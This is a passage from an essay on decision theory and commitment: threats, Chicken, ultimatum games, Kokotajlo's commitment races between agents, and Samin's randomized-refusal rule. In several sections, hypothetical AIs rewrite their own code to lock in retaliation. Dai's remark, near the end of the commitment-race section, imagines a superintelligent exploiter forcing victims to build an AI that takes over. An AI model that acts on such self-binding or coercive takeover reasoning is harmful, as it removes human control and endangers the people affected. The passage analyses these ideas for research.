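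An updateful Alice has the same trouble, because her counterpart can foresee that she will swerve. The strongest objection to reconsidering is that an agent that always does the best thing at the moment of choice cannot sincerely threaten to do something that would leave it worse off, and anyone who understands this can exploit it.

### Gauthier's change of mind

David Gauthier at first thought the objection was decisive. His 1984 article *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* argued that if a threat is rational to make, it is rational to carry out. Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) described how the philosophers divided. Kavka and Lewis treated making a threat and carrying it out as separate questions, while Dworkin and Gauthier held that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

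In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier restated his old position before giving it up. On that view, when a threat fails, the agent looks back at its original reasoning. If making the threat was rational given what the agent knew at the time, it carries the threat out, even though it now knows it would have done better never to have made it. An agent may abandon a plan if its circumstances differ greatly from those it had envisaged, or if its original reasons were bad. This is very close to the rule an updateless agent follows, and Gauthier had already defended it 25 years before Wei Dai's post.

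Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) also defended resolute choice, which means following through on a plan even when doing so has become harmful by the time one acts. Stated this broadly, the idea covers carrying out a threat that failed to deter as well as drinking the toxin in Kavka's puzzle. Gauthier came to think the two cases differ.

Gauthier starts with two farmers. One has crops that will be ready next week, and his neighbour's will be ready a week later. Both do better if they harvest together. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, returning the help would take work and bring him no benefit. But the neighbour will help only if he expects help in return, and he can tell whether an assurance is sincere. Gauthier argues that the first farmer should give the assurance and keep it, because helping and being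 helped leaves him better off than harvesting alone.

In the second story, two farmers maintain a lane together. The one who lives further along it plans to stop contributing, because he expects the other will have to maintain the stretch to the public road anyway. The farmer nearer the road threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he has no usable lane. If he had never made the threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers to having no usable lane.

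Under Gauthier's test, an agent should keep a commitment only if doing so leaves it better off than it could have expected to be had it made no commitment. Gauthier concludes that the agent in the toxin puzzle should drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. The test gives mixed results in other cases in this debate.

| Case | Outcome of keeping the commitment | Outcome with no commitment | Result of the test |
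|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin puzzle | $1 million and a day's illness | no money, no illness | keep it |
| Traveller whom a driver has taken to town | alive, $1,000 poorer | probably left in the desert | keep it |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | loses $100 | loses nothing | drop it |
| Bomb | burns to death | loses $100 | drop it |
| Chicken, after the dare | −10 | −1 | drop it |

Under the test, Alice swerves, because she would lose 10 by carrying out her policy. If she had never been firm, her counterpart would have dared, and she would have swerved and lost 1.

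Gauthier treats assurances and threats differently because only a failed threat shows the agent that he made a mistake. The farmer who made the threat believed it was his best course, and he now knows that it wasn't, however reasonable his estimate of the odds. The farmer who received help has learned nothing of the kind, because his assurance got him the help he wanted and he expected to have to keep it.

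An updateless agent would say this confuses a bad decision with bad luck, and Gauthier himself gives an example in which the test leaves someone worse off. Suppose that exchanging help at harvest is worth 8 to the first farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while harvesting alone is worth 5. A firm assurance would have an expected value of 6.4 to him. But if the exchange turns out to be worth nothing, keeping his word would leave him worse off than if he had never given it, so the test releases him. The neighbour can foresee this, and an assurance with that exception is worth only 8 to the neighbour, who can get 9 by refusing to help. He therefore refuses, and the first farmer gets 5 instead of an expected 6.4.

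MacIntosh (2022) reads Gauthier's 1994 theory as allowing assurances and ruling out threats. But in later pages Gauthier also lets an agent adopt a policy of making threats, and he compares the results of the whole policy with those of having no such policy. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose from one act of retaliation and still be better off than if it had never had the policy, and Gauthier thinks such a firm should retaliate.

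If Alice plays Chicken many times against different drivers, each success gains her 1 over giving way and each crash costs her an extra 9. At *p* = 0.05 she can expect 19 successes and one crash in 20 games, which puts her 10 ahead. Her policy passes the broader test, so on Gauthier's view she should dare even in the game where she crashes. The policy fails that test if she plays only once. A strict updateful agent would swerve in both cases if no later driver would hear about the crash, because Alice keeps her earlier gains whether or not she swerves now.

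Gauthier makes an exception for what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would be utterly disastrous for the agent to carry out. No benefits from the rest of the policy could make up for the disaster, so the agent cannot rationally carry out the threat and cannot sincerely make it. If a crash would kill Alice, this holds however many games came before.

Refusing to give in to a threat can be as ruinous as making one. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The other makes himself into someone who ignores threats, because this is his best protection. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he is given a coconut. Ignoring this threat will kill them both. Parfit reports that Gauthier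 once accepted that ignoring it would be rational but later revised his view.

The AI that refuses a half share is in a similar position if its refusal will destroy the company. Its disposition to refuse may have been the best protection available, but the other side has pressed its demand anyway, and the AI would now save far more by giving in than it would concede.

Gauthier admits that under his revised theory, a rational agent could not sincerely make an apocalyptic threat, even if making it might save the agent from serious misfortune. He concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee the best expected result from every point in time. A rule that is best by the agent's earlier expectations will sometimes require an act that the agent later expects to be disastrous, and a rule that prevents such acts will sometimes keep the agent from making a valuable commitment.

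### Binding oneself by outside means

An updateful agent can recover much of what it would otherwise lose if it removes its later self's choice or changes its later self's incentives. Gauthier describes a device for the toxin puzzle in which the person lies down on a couch just before midnight, with her hands and feet bound and a tube in her mouth. A time lock will release the toxin at eight and free her later. If the scholar accepts this as proof of her intention, the $1 million is well worth a bad night and a day's illness. Gauthier's point was that simply making up one's mind would be less trouble, but the device is still available to someone who thinks that drinking is irrational.

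Kavka uses the term "retaliation-agent" for whatever carries out a threat on the agent's behalf. It can be another person who badly wants to punish the offence, a machine programmed to retaliate automatically, or the agent's own future self after a change of values. An AI can do the equivalent of all three by handing the decision to someone else, signing an enforceable contract, or rewriting its code.

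A contract works by changing the payoffs. Suppose Alice signs an agreement to forfeit more than 9 to a third party if she swerves, and her counterpart knows this before he moves. Swerving would now lose her more than 10 in total, so even after he dares, her best act is to dare back. A normal counterpart foresees this and swerves. The contract is as effective for her as throwing away the steering wheel, and she needs no new theory of rationality to keep to it.

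An AI that cannot list in advance every demand it might face could instead build a successor that follows a general rule. A causal agent expects people who meet the successor to study it and respond to its policy, so giving it a policy that does well against them causes better results. The agent can therefore have a good causal reason to build a successor that follows the ex ante optimal policy, even though it would abandon that policy if it were making each choice itself as it came.

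The successor would not be updateless about everything, because its designer can influence only predictions that nobody has made yet. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note that if a predictor relies on a person's DNA at birth, a CDT agent sees no benefit at any later time in committing to please that predictor. A causal AI would likewise build a successor that refuses blackmailers who study the successor but pays those who worked from an old copy of the original AI.

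The successor may then hold its position in the same circumstances as an agent with updateless principles, but it does so because of how it was built. Although the designer had a reason to install the rule, an updateful agent sees no reason to obey it once deterrence has failed. A designer who has kept an override will use it at that point. A normal counterpart who knows about the override will expect this and dare, so the device works only if the designer gives up the power to undo it.

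The agent must also have had time to install the commitment device. An updateful AI that first learns of a demand when it is made cannot go back and commit to a response, and it is not bound by a commitment it would have made had it thought of it earlier. An updateless AI may act on that commitment anyway.

Kavka also points out that an agent that is already willing to retaliate, and is successfully deterring a disaster, may be wrong to rid itself of that willingness. An updateful AI would likewise keep a retaliation program as long as the program deterred attacks. It would want to remove the program after an attack, once deterrence had failed and the program could only do harm.

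### FDT as a theory of commitment

MacAskill says that if FDT is a theory of which way of deciding is best to have, it is a different kind of theory from CDT and EDT. Some sympathisers of FDT propose accepting this and calling it a theory of commitment, which identifies the later choices that an agent should remove from its own control, rather than a theory of choice, which identifies the best act now.

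Under this proposal, an agent makes one general resolution to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. It then refuses the blackmailer, pays the driver who rescued it from the desert, and takes the left box in Bomb. It can take that box without believing that burning to death is the rational act, because it is keeping a resolution it had good reason to make.

This brings the two sides closer, but it weakens the updateless one. If taking the left box isn't the rational act, an agent that can still break its resolution needs some other reason to keep it. It might value loyalty to its earlier self for its own sake. If Alice values that loyalty at more than 9, daring back is her best act by ordinary reasoning, just as it was under the contract. If she doesn't, and nothing physically prevents her from swerving, the proposal gives her no argument against swerving. Whether a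 person could keep such a resolution in front of a live bomb is a psychological question.

### When causal reasoning favours firmness

CDT sometimes recommends the ex ante optimal policy without any device. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends CDT by asking how anyone could stage the standard Newcomb's problem, in which the box that may hold $1 million is closed. A predictor could do fairly well by using statistical patterns in people's histories and characteristics. Nothing the chooser thinks after the prediction can change what is in the box, and Neal argues that taking both boxes is then rational.

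Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulated person would be conscious too, and the chooser could not tell which of the two she was. Her choice might then cause the predictor to fill the box, so CDT would recommend taking only the closed box. Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer in both cases. He is writing about Newcomb's problem, not threats, but the difference between simulation and statistics matters for Alice too. If her counterpart is relying on statistics about drivers like her, an Alice who follows CDT has no reason to dare back.

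Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigate how far this reasoning extends. If a Newcomb chooser thinks it equally likely that she is real or simulated, taking one box is worth

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

more to her than taking two. They ask whether similar beliefs about who or where one is can reconcile CDT with the ex ante optimal policy in general. Their standard for that policy is evidential, so it counts everything that an agent's policy is evidence for.

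Whether CDT can accept every ex ante optimal policy depends on how other parties' behaviour varies with the probabilities in the agent's own policy. If their behaviour is differentiable in those probabilities, CDT accepts every such policy given suitable beliefs. If it jumps, then in some cases no reasonable beliefs of this kind always reconcile CDT with ex ante optimality. A counterpart's behaviour jumps if he knows exactly how likely Alice is to dare and switches from daring to swerving once that probability passes a threshold, so the result for differentiable behaviour doesn't apply to him.

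Even where the result holds, CDT may also accept worse policies. Suppose a normal counterpart runs one simulation of Alice facing a dare and makes his best reply to what she does in it, while a crazy one dares without simulating anyone. Alice sees a dare and weights each situation she might be in by how often someone who sees a dare would be in it.

If Alice expects drivers like her to dare back, the real Alice never sees a normal counterpart dare. At *p* = 0.05, an Alice who sees her counterpart dare is therefore 95% likely to be in a simulation, where daring back raises the real Alice's payoff by 1, and 5% likely to be facing a crazy counterpart, where it lowers her payoff by 9. Daring back is better by 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 on average, which is exactly the gap between the two policies before the game.

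If she expects drivers like her to swerve, normal counterparts dare, and she is as likely to be facing one as to be in his simulation. Daring back would then risk a crash far more often, so swerving is better by about 4. Both policies are consistent with CDT, and which one a causal Alice follows depends on what she already expects herself to do.

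## The objection that updateless agents commit too early and collide

A firm policy helps an agent only if others adapt to it, so each agent has a reason to commit before the others do. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this "commitment race" pushes agents to commit before they have thought enough, and that two of them can bind themselves to policies that together ruin both. Updateless agents are especially exposed because they keep judging their policies by their early beliefs after they have acquired better ones.

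### Why each agent wants to commit first

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents he calls consequentialists, which choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about, even if somebody made them worse on purpose. He describes it as both a bully and a coward. It threatens anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and it gives in to credible threats unless it has enough of a reputation to protect. The updateful Alice is a coward in this sense, since she swerves whenever her counterpart has dared.

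When two consequentialists meet, each adapts to any commitment it knows the other has made. If Alice commits to not swerving before she knows what the other driver will do, and he then learns of it, his best response is to swerve. The same is true for her if he commits first and she learns of it. Each therefore gains by committing before learning about the other. Each can also see that the other has the same incentive, which is a reason to commit even sooner. Committing sooner leaves them less time to work out whether the commitment is a good one.

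An agent commits "first" in this sense if it commits before learning about the other agent, even if it does so at a later date. Kokotajlo describes agents that learn about one another on separate timelines, each submitting to the commitments it has learned about so far. Suppose one AI is built ten years before another. The younger AI can win the race before it is built if the older one works out what it will demand and adapts its plans to that.

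Yudkowsky gave an example of this in a 2018 exchange about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A CDT agent will offer $9.99 if it expects the other player to refuse anything less. An agent that reasons functionally can simulate the CDT agent, discover this, and become a player who refuses anything less. Yudkowsky thought the CDT agent could not escape by building a tougher successor, even with years to do it, because the other agent would foresee the attempt and ignore it. Michael Cohen, arguing the other side, doubted that the later agent could say which agents counted as successors.

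Knowing more can therefore be a handicap. When a commenter suggested that the better-informed agent should win the race, Kokotajlo replied that an ignorant agent could commit to a plan that favours itself and to war if anyone resists. A better-informed agent that knows of this commitment and adapts to it will go along with the plan. Wei Dai has since warned that an AI could weaken its own position by simulating another agent for too long, because this gives the other agent a reason to commit to accepting only deals in its own favour.

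Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or take the larger share of a growing pot. Both do well if they keep passing, but each would like to take the larger share just before the other does. Similarly, consequentialists as a group would do better if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

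Kokotajlo thinks that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so a consequentialist has a strong incentive to rewrite itself as an updateless agent as early as it can. The beliefs it holds at that moment become the prior it uses to judge its policies from then on. Macé and colleagues also worry about committing this early, and add that a hasty AI may not have conceived of some important possibilities. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad that he'd had no way to bind himself.

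One commenter suggested to Kokotajlo that an updateless agent has no need to hurry, since it could wait until a threat arrived and then do whatever it would have committed to beforehand, had it thought about it with its present intelligence. Kokotajlo replied that he had heard of various ways to construct this hypothetical earlier self and that, as far as he remembered, each failed in a different way. An earlier self that knows most of what the agent knows now also knows that the threat is coming and may decide to give in, while one that knows much less may commit to something foolish.

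### Two drivers who each expect the other to yield

So far, only Alice has had a policy to choose, while her counterpart either adapted to it or didn't. Suppose she meets Ben, another updateless driver with the same payoffs. Each is 95% confident that the other will read its policy and yield, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will dare regardless. As in Alice's original game, always daring is worth −0.5 to each of them and giving way is worth −1, so both commit to daring. Each then sees the other dare, and both lose 10.

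Both drivers did the arithmetic correctly and chose the ex ante optimal policy, but each was wrong to believe that the other was 95% likely to adapt. Alice expected Ben to respond to her policy, while he was making the same calculation and expecting her to respond to his. Each turned out to be the "crazy" counterpart to whom the other had given a 5% chance. At most one of them could have been right, because each planned to refuse to yield and expected the other to give way.

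A defender of updateless decision theory can no longer call this crash rare bad luck that the policy allowed for. If one counterpart in 20 is crazy, a thousand drivers who always dare lose about 500 in total. If those thousand drivers meet one another instead, all 500 meetings end in a crash and they lose 10,000. If they had all resolved to give way, they would have lost at most 1,000.

Updateful drivers who can still steer would avoid the crash, because even if both had planned to dare, each would see the other coming and swerve. Updateless drivers who had committed to dare would see the same thing but keep their commitment and crash.

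Always daring is the better policy only while fewer than one in ten of the drivers Alice might meet will dare regardless of her policy. Committing therefore becomes a worse policy as more drivers accept the argument for it. Alice could allow for this if she knew how many others had already committed. But if she looks at Ben and sees that he has committed, she will yield, so a driver who wants to win the race has a reason not to look.

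One commenter proposed wearing a blindfold as a defence. A blindfolded driver can't see whether the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel, so the other gains nothing by throwing it out. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is much like making a commitment, because it means acting on one's prior in the hope that others will notice and adapt. The drivers can still crash if each puts on a blindfold believing that the other probably hasn't.

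### Two AIs that refuse to be bullied

The drivers collide because each wants the better outcome for itself. Kokotajlo also describes a collision between two AIs that only want to protect themselves. Each thinks briefly about game theory, then rewrites itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. But one counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Many years later they meet, learn about each other and end up in an all-out war.

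The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no agreement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

The two solutions coincide when the parties divide a sum of money that both value in the same way, but they can differ when one party has less to gain. Suppose the AIs must agree on how to share 100 hours on a supercomputer, or neither can use it. One AI could use all 100 hours, and the other could use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 hours each, because 50 × 50 is the largest product they can reach. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI 66.7 hours and the second 33.3, so that each gets two-thirds of what it could have used. If the first AI follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second follows Nash, they ask for 116.7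 hours between them. Each believes its own request is fair and the other's is bullying, so each punishes the other.

If the two AIs swapped definitions of fairness, the first would ask for 50 hours and the second for 33.3, leaving 16.7 hours unclaimed. Different definitions therefore lead to a fight only when each AI's definition favours itself. But if two AIs bargain over many things, and which of them has more to gain varies, they will eventually reach such a case.

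An obvious response is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the race makes them commit while they still know too little, and that even AIs wiser than people could make mistakes nobody has anticipated. One commenter suggested that an AI commit only to a procedure, in which it and its bargaining partner agree on a shared model of the world and then apply a bargaining solution to it. Both sides could then keep learning about the facts, but they would still have to decide which solutions to accept, and that is what the two AIs disagreed about.

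Another suggestion was to add exceptions to a commitment, so that an AI would punish bullying unless it met an agent with a particular commitment. Kokotajlo answered that thinking of the right exceptions takes a long time, and that the AI may meanwhile realise that another agent will threaten it whatever it does. If the AI is a coward, it will add an exception for that agent and so lose the commitment race.

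People rarely ruin one another by committing too early, and Kokotajlo considers whether AIs would be different. An AI might be able to bind itself permanently by altering its code, which a person can't do. Its commitments may also be more credible, and it may be harder to retaliate against. He adds that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially when no authority governs them.

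*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) describes the same collision, in which both sides commit to severe threats before looking at what the other has done, but treats it as a problem that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could solve. Kokotajlo worries about an earlier stage. An AI might pick up consequentialist habits from its designers or surroundings while it is still fairly unsophisticated, and already be caught in a race by the time it can rewrite itself into something better.

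### Agents that know they reason alike

Yudkowsky's objection is more fundamental. He says he invented timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, because he doubted that two agents who knew each other to be perfectly rational would have to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, and he recommends the same suspicion towards commitment races. If two agents recognise that they are using the same reasoning, each can choose a policy for both of them, and neither would choose one that leads to a crash.

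Suppose Alice knows that Ben will reach whatever conclusion she reaches. She can then rule out the outcome in which she dares and he yields, because a decision to dare is a decision that both will dare. They would do better to let a public coin toss decide who dares and who swerves. Each then expects

½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) = −0.5.

This is exactly what each had hoped to get by committing, and nobody crashes.

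Alice doesn't need to be sure that the other driver reasons as she does. Let *s* be her prior probability that the other driver does and will match her policy, and suppose that 5% of the remaining drivers are crazy. Always daring is then worth −10 × (*s* + 0.05 × (1 − *s*)), which is worse than giving way when *s* is above 1/19, or about 5%. A small chance of meeting someone like herself is therefore enough to keep Alice from committing, which makes the reply stronger.

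The same reasoning might slow the race to commit. Dai pointed to a remark from a 2009 discussion that an agent can't always gain by thinking less before it commits, because its opponents' decisions may be correlated with its own, so they may think less too. He saw this as a possible solution, but was uneasy about having to use such arguments to decide how long an AI should think.

However, agents have to recognise their similarity before they commit. Another participant in the discussion with Yudkowsky objected that the whole problem is that agents lack this common knowledge when they choose their policies. Agents may also disagree about which joint policy to adopt. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious candidate, but many bargaining problems have several outcomes that look fair. Even in Chicken, Ben might insist on a coin weighted nine to one in his favour. Alice would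 then expect −0.9, which is still better than the −1 she would get by giving way. They could race to fix the coin's weighting just as they raced to dare.

The danger is greatest when agents have different priors. Alice and Ben may follow the same decision theory but start from different beliefs, so that her conclusion is a poor guide to his. If each assigns a probability below 1/19 to meeting a driver who has reached the same conclusion, both commit. They may discover how alike they are when they meet, but an updateless agent does not change its policy after learning something its prior already covered. The reply from similar reasoning works for agents whose priors gave enough weight to the similarity from the start, but those agents were already the least likely to commit too early.

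Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents that would "act like idiots" when facing an apparently committed opponent, and he proposes a fairness rule under which agents don't gain by making excessive demands. Kokotajlo agrees that agents worth calling rational will probably handle such situations safely. But he points out that if experts were asked today what rationality is, they would offer CDT, EDT or standard game theory, all of which are consequentialist in his sense, and he isn't confident that people will build anything better.

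The other participant also objected that an agent that carries out a ruinous commitment need not be stupid. It may have committed for benefits that were reasonable to expect at the time, and it may refuse to revise its prior for fear of losing bargaining power. This is a fair description of Alice. The disagreement then depends on whether advanced AIs will all come to make decisions the same way and expect this of one another. The participant thought there was a substantial probability that they won't, partly because well-informed people still disagree about what counts as winning in decision theory's thought experiments.

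### Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

If different priors cause the collision, agents might avoid it by judging their policies from a shared prior. A proposal on LessWrong is that each agent should honour the commitments it would have made behind a veil of ignorance, before it knew who it was or what it valued. An agent in that position could turn out to be either party to a race, so it would want to avoid a destructive one. If Alice didn't know whether she was Alice or Ben, she would have no reason to prefer a policy that favours one driver, and would choose the coin toss over the crash.

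The proposal's author noted that an agent that has set aside its values, beliefs and place in the world has no obvious prior left to reason with. To solve this, the author suggested a prior that stands out so clearly that many different agents would settle on it without communicating. The prior should be easy to reason about, and nobody should be able to suspect that an agent picked it for its own advantage.

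Soto doubted that this would remove the race in general. Suppose most minds regard five different priors as natural choices, and one of them is slightly better for one agent and slightly worse for another. The agent it favours could commit early to using only that prior, hoping the others would then use it too. The agents would then be racing over which prior to use.

Soto also thought that a veil might favour aggressive commitments. Someone behind it doesn't know whether they will be a powerful agent or a weak one. If some powerful agents would gain enormously from making tough demands, the chance of being one of them could outweigh the risk of being one of their victims. The proposal's author replied that the tough demands would then be the best outcome. Soto disagreed, giving the example of an agent whose utility grows exponentially with the number of paperclips it makes. His own utility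 grows at most in proportion to the number of happy people, and he would not want all his resources to become paperclips just because another agent wanted them so intensely.

Soto acknowledged that a shared veil might still prevent most commitment races in the real world. But he claimed that no solution works for every possible set of agents, so anyone who expects AIs to coordinate has to argue from the priors that actual AIs are likely to have.

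### How Kokotajlo and Dai have described the problem since

Kokotajlo called his original claims strong, but vaguely stated and weakly held. In a note from September 2020, he described the problem as one of the most important things to think about. In later discussion, he accepted that there may be no simple algorithm in the same family as EDT, CDT and UDT that performs well among many different agents that can study one another and modify themselves. Many people might do better in such conditions than the best algorithm of this kind. He suggested considering other approaches, such as an idealised wise human with good tools and plenty of time to think.

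Dai wrote that he had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that others had got stuck at roughly the same place. He was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He thought every agent might simply try to win the races as cleverly as it can, or agents might mix racing with trading. He considered this a fundamental challenge to decision theory, and warned against thinking that people already know roughly what an AI should do and only have to get it to do that. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution would need, without claiming to have derived one.

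Kokotajlo and Dai differ more over how badly things are likely to go. Kokotajlo calls the situation "extremely messy, but not necessarily grim", and expects AIs to handle it better than people do. He points out that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. Dai replies that people are bad at resisting threats, and that AIs that learn from or defer to people may be no better. He also thinks exploitation could become much worse. Exploiters today have to keep their victims alive and prevent them from rebelling, but a superintelligent exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI with the exploiter's goals and let it take over.

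Kokotajlo is optimistic partly because the incentives depend on which agents one expects to meet. An agent that expects to meet only consequentialists has a strong reason to commit to exploitative demands. If it instead expects many of the agents it meets to have defences against exploitation, it should expect such demands to waste its resources at best, and they may lead the others to unite against it before it can act. He thinks AIs are unlikely to start out as pure consequentialists unless somebody designs them that way, and that they may acquire some of the defences people have evolved or learned.

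## The reply that well-designed updateless agents avoid ruinous postures

An updateless agent can choose a subtler policy than always daring or always refusing. Yudkowsky and those who share his view expect a capable agent to give way most of the time and hold firm just often enough that nobody profits by pushing it around. Such an agent would seldom have to do anything ruinous after learning that its counterpart won't back down.

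Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* explains the policy these optimists have in mind. He writes about agents that follow logical decision theory (LDT), a family that includes FDT and UDT, and takes the basic rule from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky.

### Refusing an unfair offer some of the time

Suppose two players are splitting 10 in an ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both with nothing, and the responder thinks 5 each is fair. If the responder accepts any offer, a proposer who knows this will offer 1 and keep 9. If it refuses anything below 5, the proposer does best by offering 5. But a responder that always refuses low offers gets nothing when the proposer makes one, even if the proposer has made an honest mistake about what is fair.

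Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder refuses only as often as it must to make an unfair offer unprofitable. An offer of 4 leaves 6 for the proposer. If the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, the proposer expects just under

6 × 5/6 = 5,

which is slightly less than it would get by offering 5. The responder expects about 3.3 instead of nothing. In general, a responder who thinks the proposer's fair share is *F* accepts a demand for a larger share *D* with a probability just under *F*/*D*. Even an offer of 1 has better than an even chance, because 5/9 is about 56%.

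The responder leaves a slightly wider margin below *F*/*D* as the demand grows, so the proposer does a little worse by demanding 7 than by demanding 6. This is meant only to remove the gain from an unfair demand. In Yudkowsky's story, children who have learned the rule stop getting angry when someone refuses them, because they know nobody is punishing them.

A reader of Samin's post suggested a simpler rule, under which the responder accepts 4 out of 10 40% of the time and 1 out of 10 10% of the time. The proposer again does best by offering 5. But this responder expects only 1.6 from an offer of 4, less than half of what it gets under Yudkowsky's rule, and turns down even a fair offer half the time. Samin points out that under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts as often as it can without rewarding unfair offers.

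### When the parties disagree about what is fair

The rule also limits the losses when both sides are sincere. Suppose A asks for 6 and thinks this is fair, while B thinks A's fair share is only 4. B accepts with a probability just under 4/6. A then expects about 4, B expects about 2.7, and together they lose about a third of the pie on average.

| B's response when A asks for 6 | A expects | B expects | Average loss |
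|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 6 | 4 | none |
| Randomise, thinking A's fair share is 5 | just under 5 | about 3.3 | one-sixth of the pie |
| Randomise, thinking A's fair share is 4 | just under 4 | about 2.7 | one-third of the pie |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | the whole pie |

Both parties do better than they would if B always refused. B still gets less than the 4 it would have got by accepting, but its policy gives A no reason to exaggerate its idea of a fair share.

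In Kokotajlo's war, two AIs with different definitions of fairness spend years trying to destroy each other. By the same arithmetic, Yudkowsky's rule would make their conflict much less destructive. In the example of the 100 supercomputer hours, the first AI asks for 66.7 hours, and the second thinks the first should have 50. If the second AI follows the rule, it accepts with a probability just under 50/66.7, which is about three in four. The first AI can then expect about 50 hours and the second about 25, so they waste about a quarter of the hours on average.

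If the AI that held out for 60% of the joint profits had counted an even split as fair, it would have accepted half at once and never had a costly posture to defend.

### A softer policy for Alice

Samin applies the rule to Chicken as well. In his version, a driver who dares while the other swerves gets 5, the one who swerves gets −1, and a crash costs each of them 100. He takes 2 as the fair result, because the drivers can get it by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If the other driver has committed to daring, the agent swerves with a probability of 97%. The committed driver then expects

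0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85,

which is less than the 2 it would have got from the coin.

So far Alice has chosen between always daring and always giving way. Suppose that her counterpart's payoffs mirror hers, so that he loses 1 if he swerves while she dares and 10 if they crash. A small chance of a crash is then enough to deter a normal counterpart. If Alice dares back 11% of the time, he expects −1.1 from daring and −1 from swerving, so he swerves. This deters him as well as always daring back would, and against a crazy counterpart she loses about 2 on average instead of 10.

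She could also ask for less and offer her counterpart a fair coin toss, which is worth −0.5 to each of them. A 6% chance that she dares back is then enough to deter him from daring, because he would expect −0.6 from it.

| Alice's response to a dare | Against a normal counterpart | Against a crazy counterpart | Value at *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | he swerves: 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Dare 11% of the time | he swerves: 0 | −1.99 | −0.1 |
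| Offer a coin toss, and dare 6% of the time if he dares anyway | he accepts the toss: −0.5 | −1.54 | −0.55 |
| Always swerve | he dares: −1 | −1 | −1 |

This is good evidence for the optimists' claim that a rigid posture is rarely best. If there is any chance of meeting a crazy counterpart, always daring does worse than daring 11% of the time. Always daring does better than giving way only if fewer than one counterpart in ten is crazy, while daring 11% of the time does better than giving way until about half of them are.

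The table gives less support to fairness. By Alice's own prior, offering the coin toss is worth less than threatening a crash to make normal counterparts swerve. The coin toss becomes attractive when she might meet drivers like Ben, who are also choosing a policy and may not yield to hers.

Alice can rely on a small chance of daring only if her counterpart knows the probability but not the result of the draw, and she knows roughly how much he would lose in a crash. If he could foresee the result, he would dare whenever she was going to swerve. She could prevent this by using a quantum source of randomness, which even a much more powerful computer cannot predict. If he would lose only 5 in a crash, she would have to dare back more than 20% of the time.

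Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs never to give in. An agent with partial information can sometimes give in, but only as often as it is certain it can without encouraging threats. A poorly informed Alice would therefore go back to always daring, and would lose the full 10 if her counterpart turned out to be crazy.

### The agent still has to follow through

Randomising makes ruinous acts rarer, but the agent must still sometimes carry them out. Suppose a responder is offered 4 and its random draw comes up "refuse". Refusing would now get it nothing, so an updateful responder accepts the 4. A proposer who foresees this knows that the draw has no effect, and so offers as little as it likes.

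Alice's policy also requires her, in 11 out of 100 encounters with crazy drivers, to cause a crash that she knows will leave her 9 worse off than swerving and will deter nobody. The optimists have made such crashes less common, but anyone who thought it irrational for Alice to dare back against a crazy driver can still raise the same objection. If a crash would destroy her, or the company an AI is bargaining for, even a small chance of having to go through with it may be too much.

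An agent also has to decide what to do if the other side comes back after a refusal. One of Samin's readers noticed that a responder who judges each new offer separately invites the proposer to start very low and improve its offer only when refused. The responder then never gets more than a fair share and often gets less. The reader suggested ignoring all later offers that are worse than fair. Samin replied that the proposer could still exploit this by first demanding 9 and then offering 5 if refused. If the responder accepts the first demand about half the time, the proposer expects

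½ × 9 + ½ × 5 = 7.

Samin would instead have the responder reject every opening offer, keep making counteroffers until the other side won't improve its offer any further, and only then make the draw. The reader objected that a proposer may have honest reasons to return with a better offer. It might have tried its alternative and found it worse than expected, or learned something about the value of the goods. A responder that refuses to reopen talks will miss such deals, but one that reopens them can't always tell new information from a bargaining tactic. Neither Samin nor the reader had a rule that handles both cases.

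### Stones and boulders

Kokotajlo's race depends on agents giving way to commitments that others have already made. Samin argues that a commitment should not have this effect. He imagines a stone with "Threat" written on it, which represents a player whose behaviour is fixed and whose payoffs the agent knows. In his view, the agent should respond to the stone exactly as it would to anyone else making the same demand, even though its response won't change what the stone does. If agents give way to stones, other players will have a reason to fix their own behaviour in the same way.

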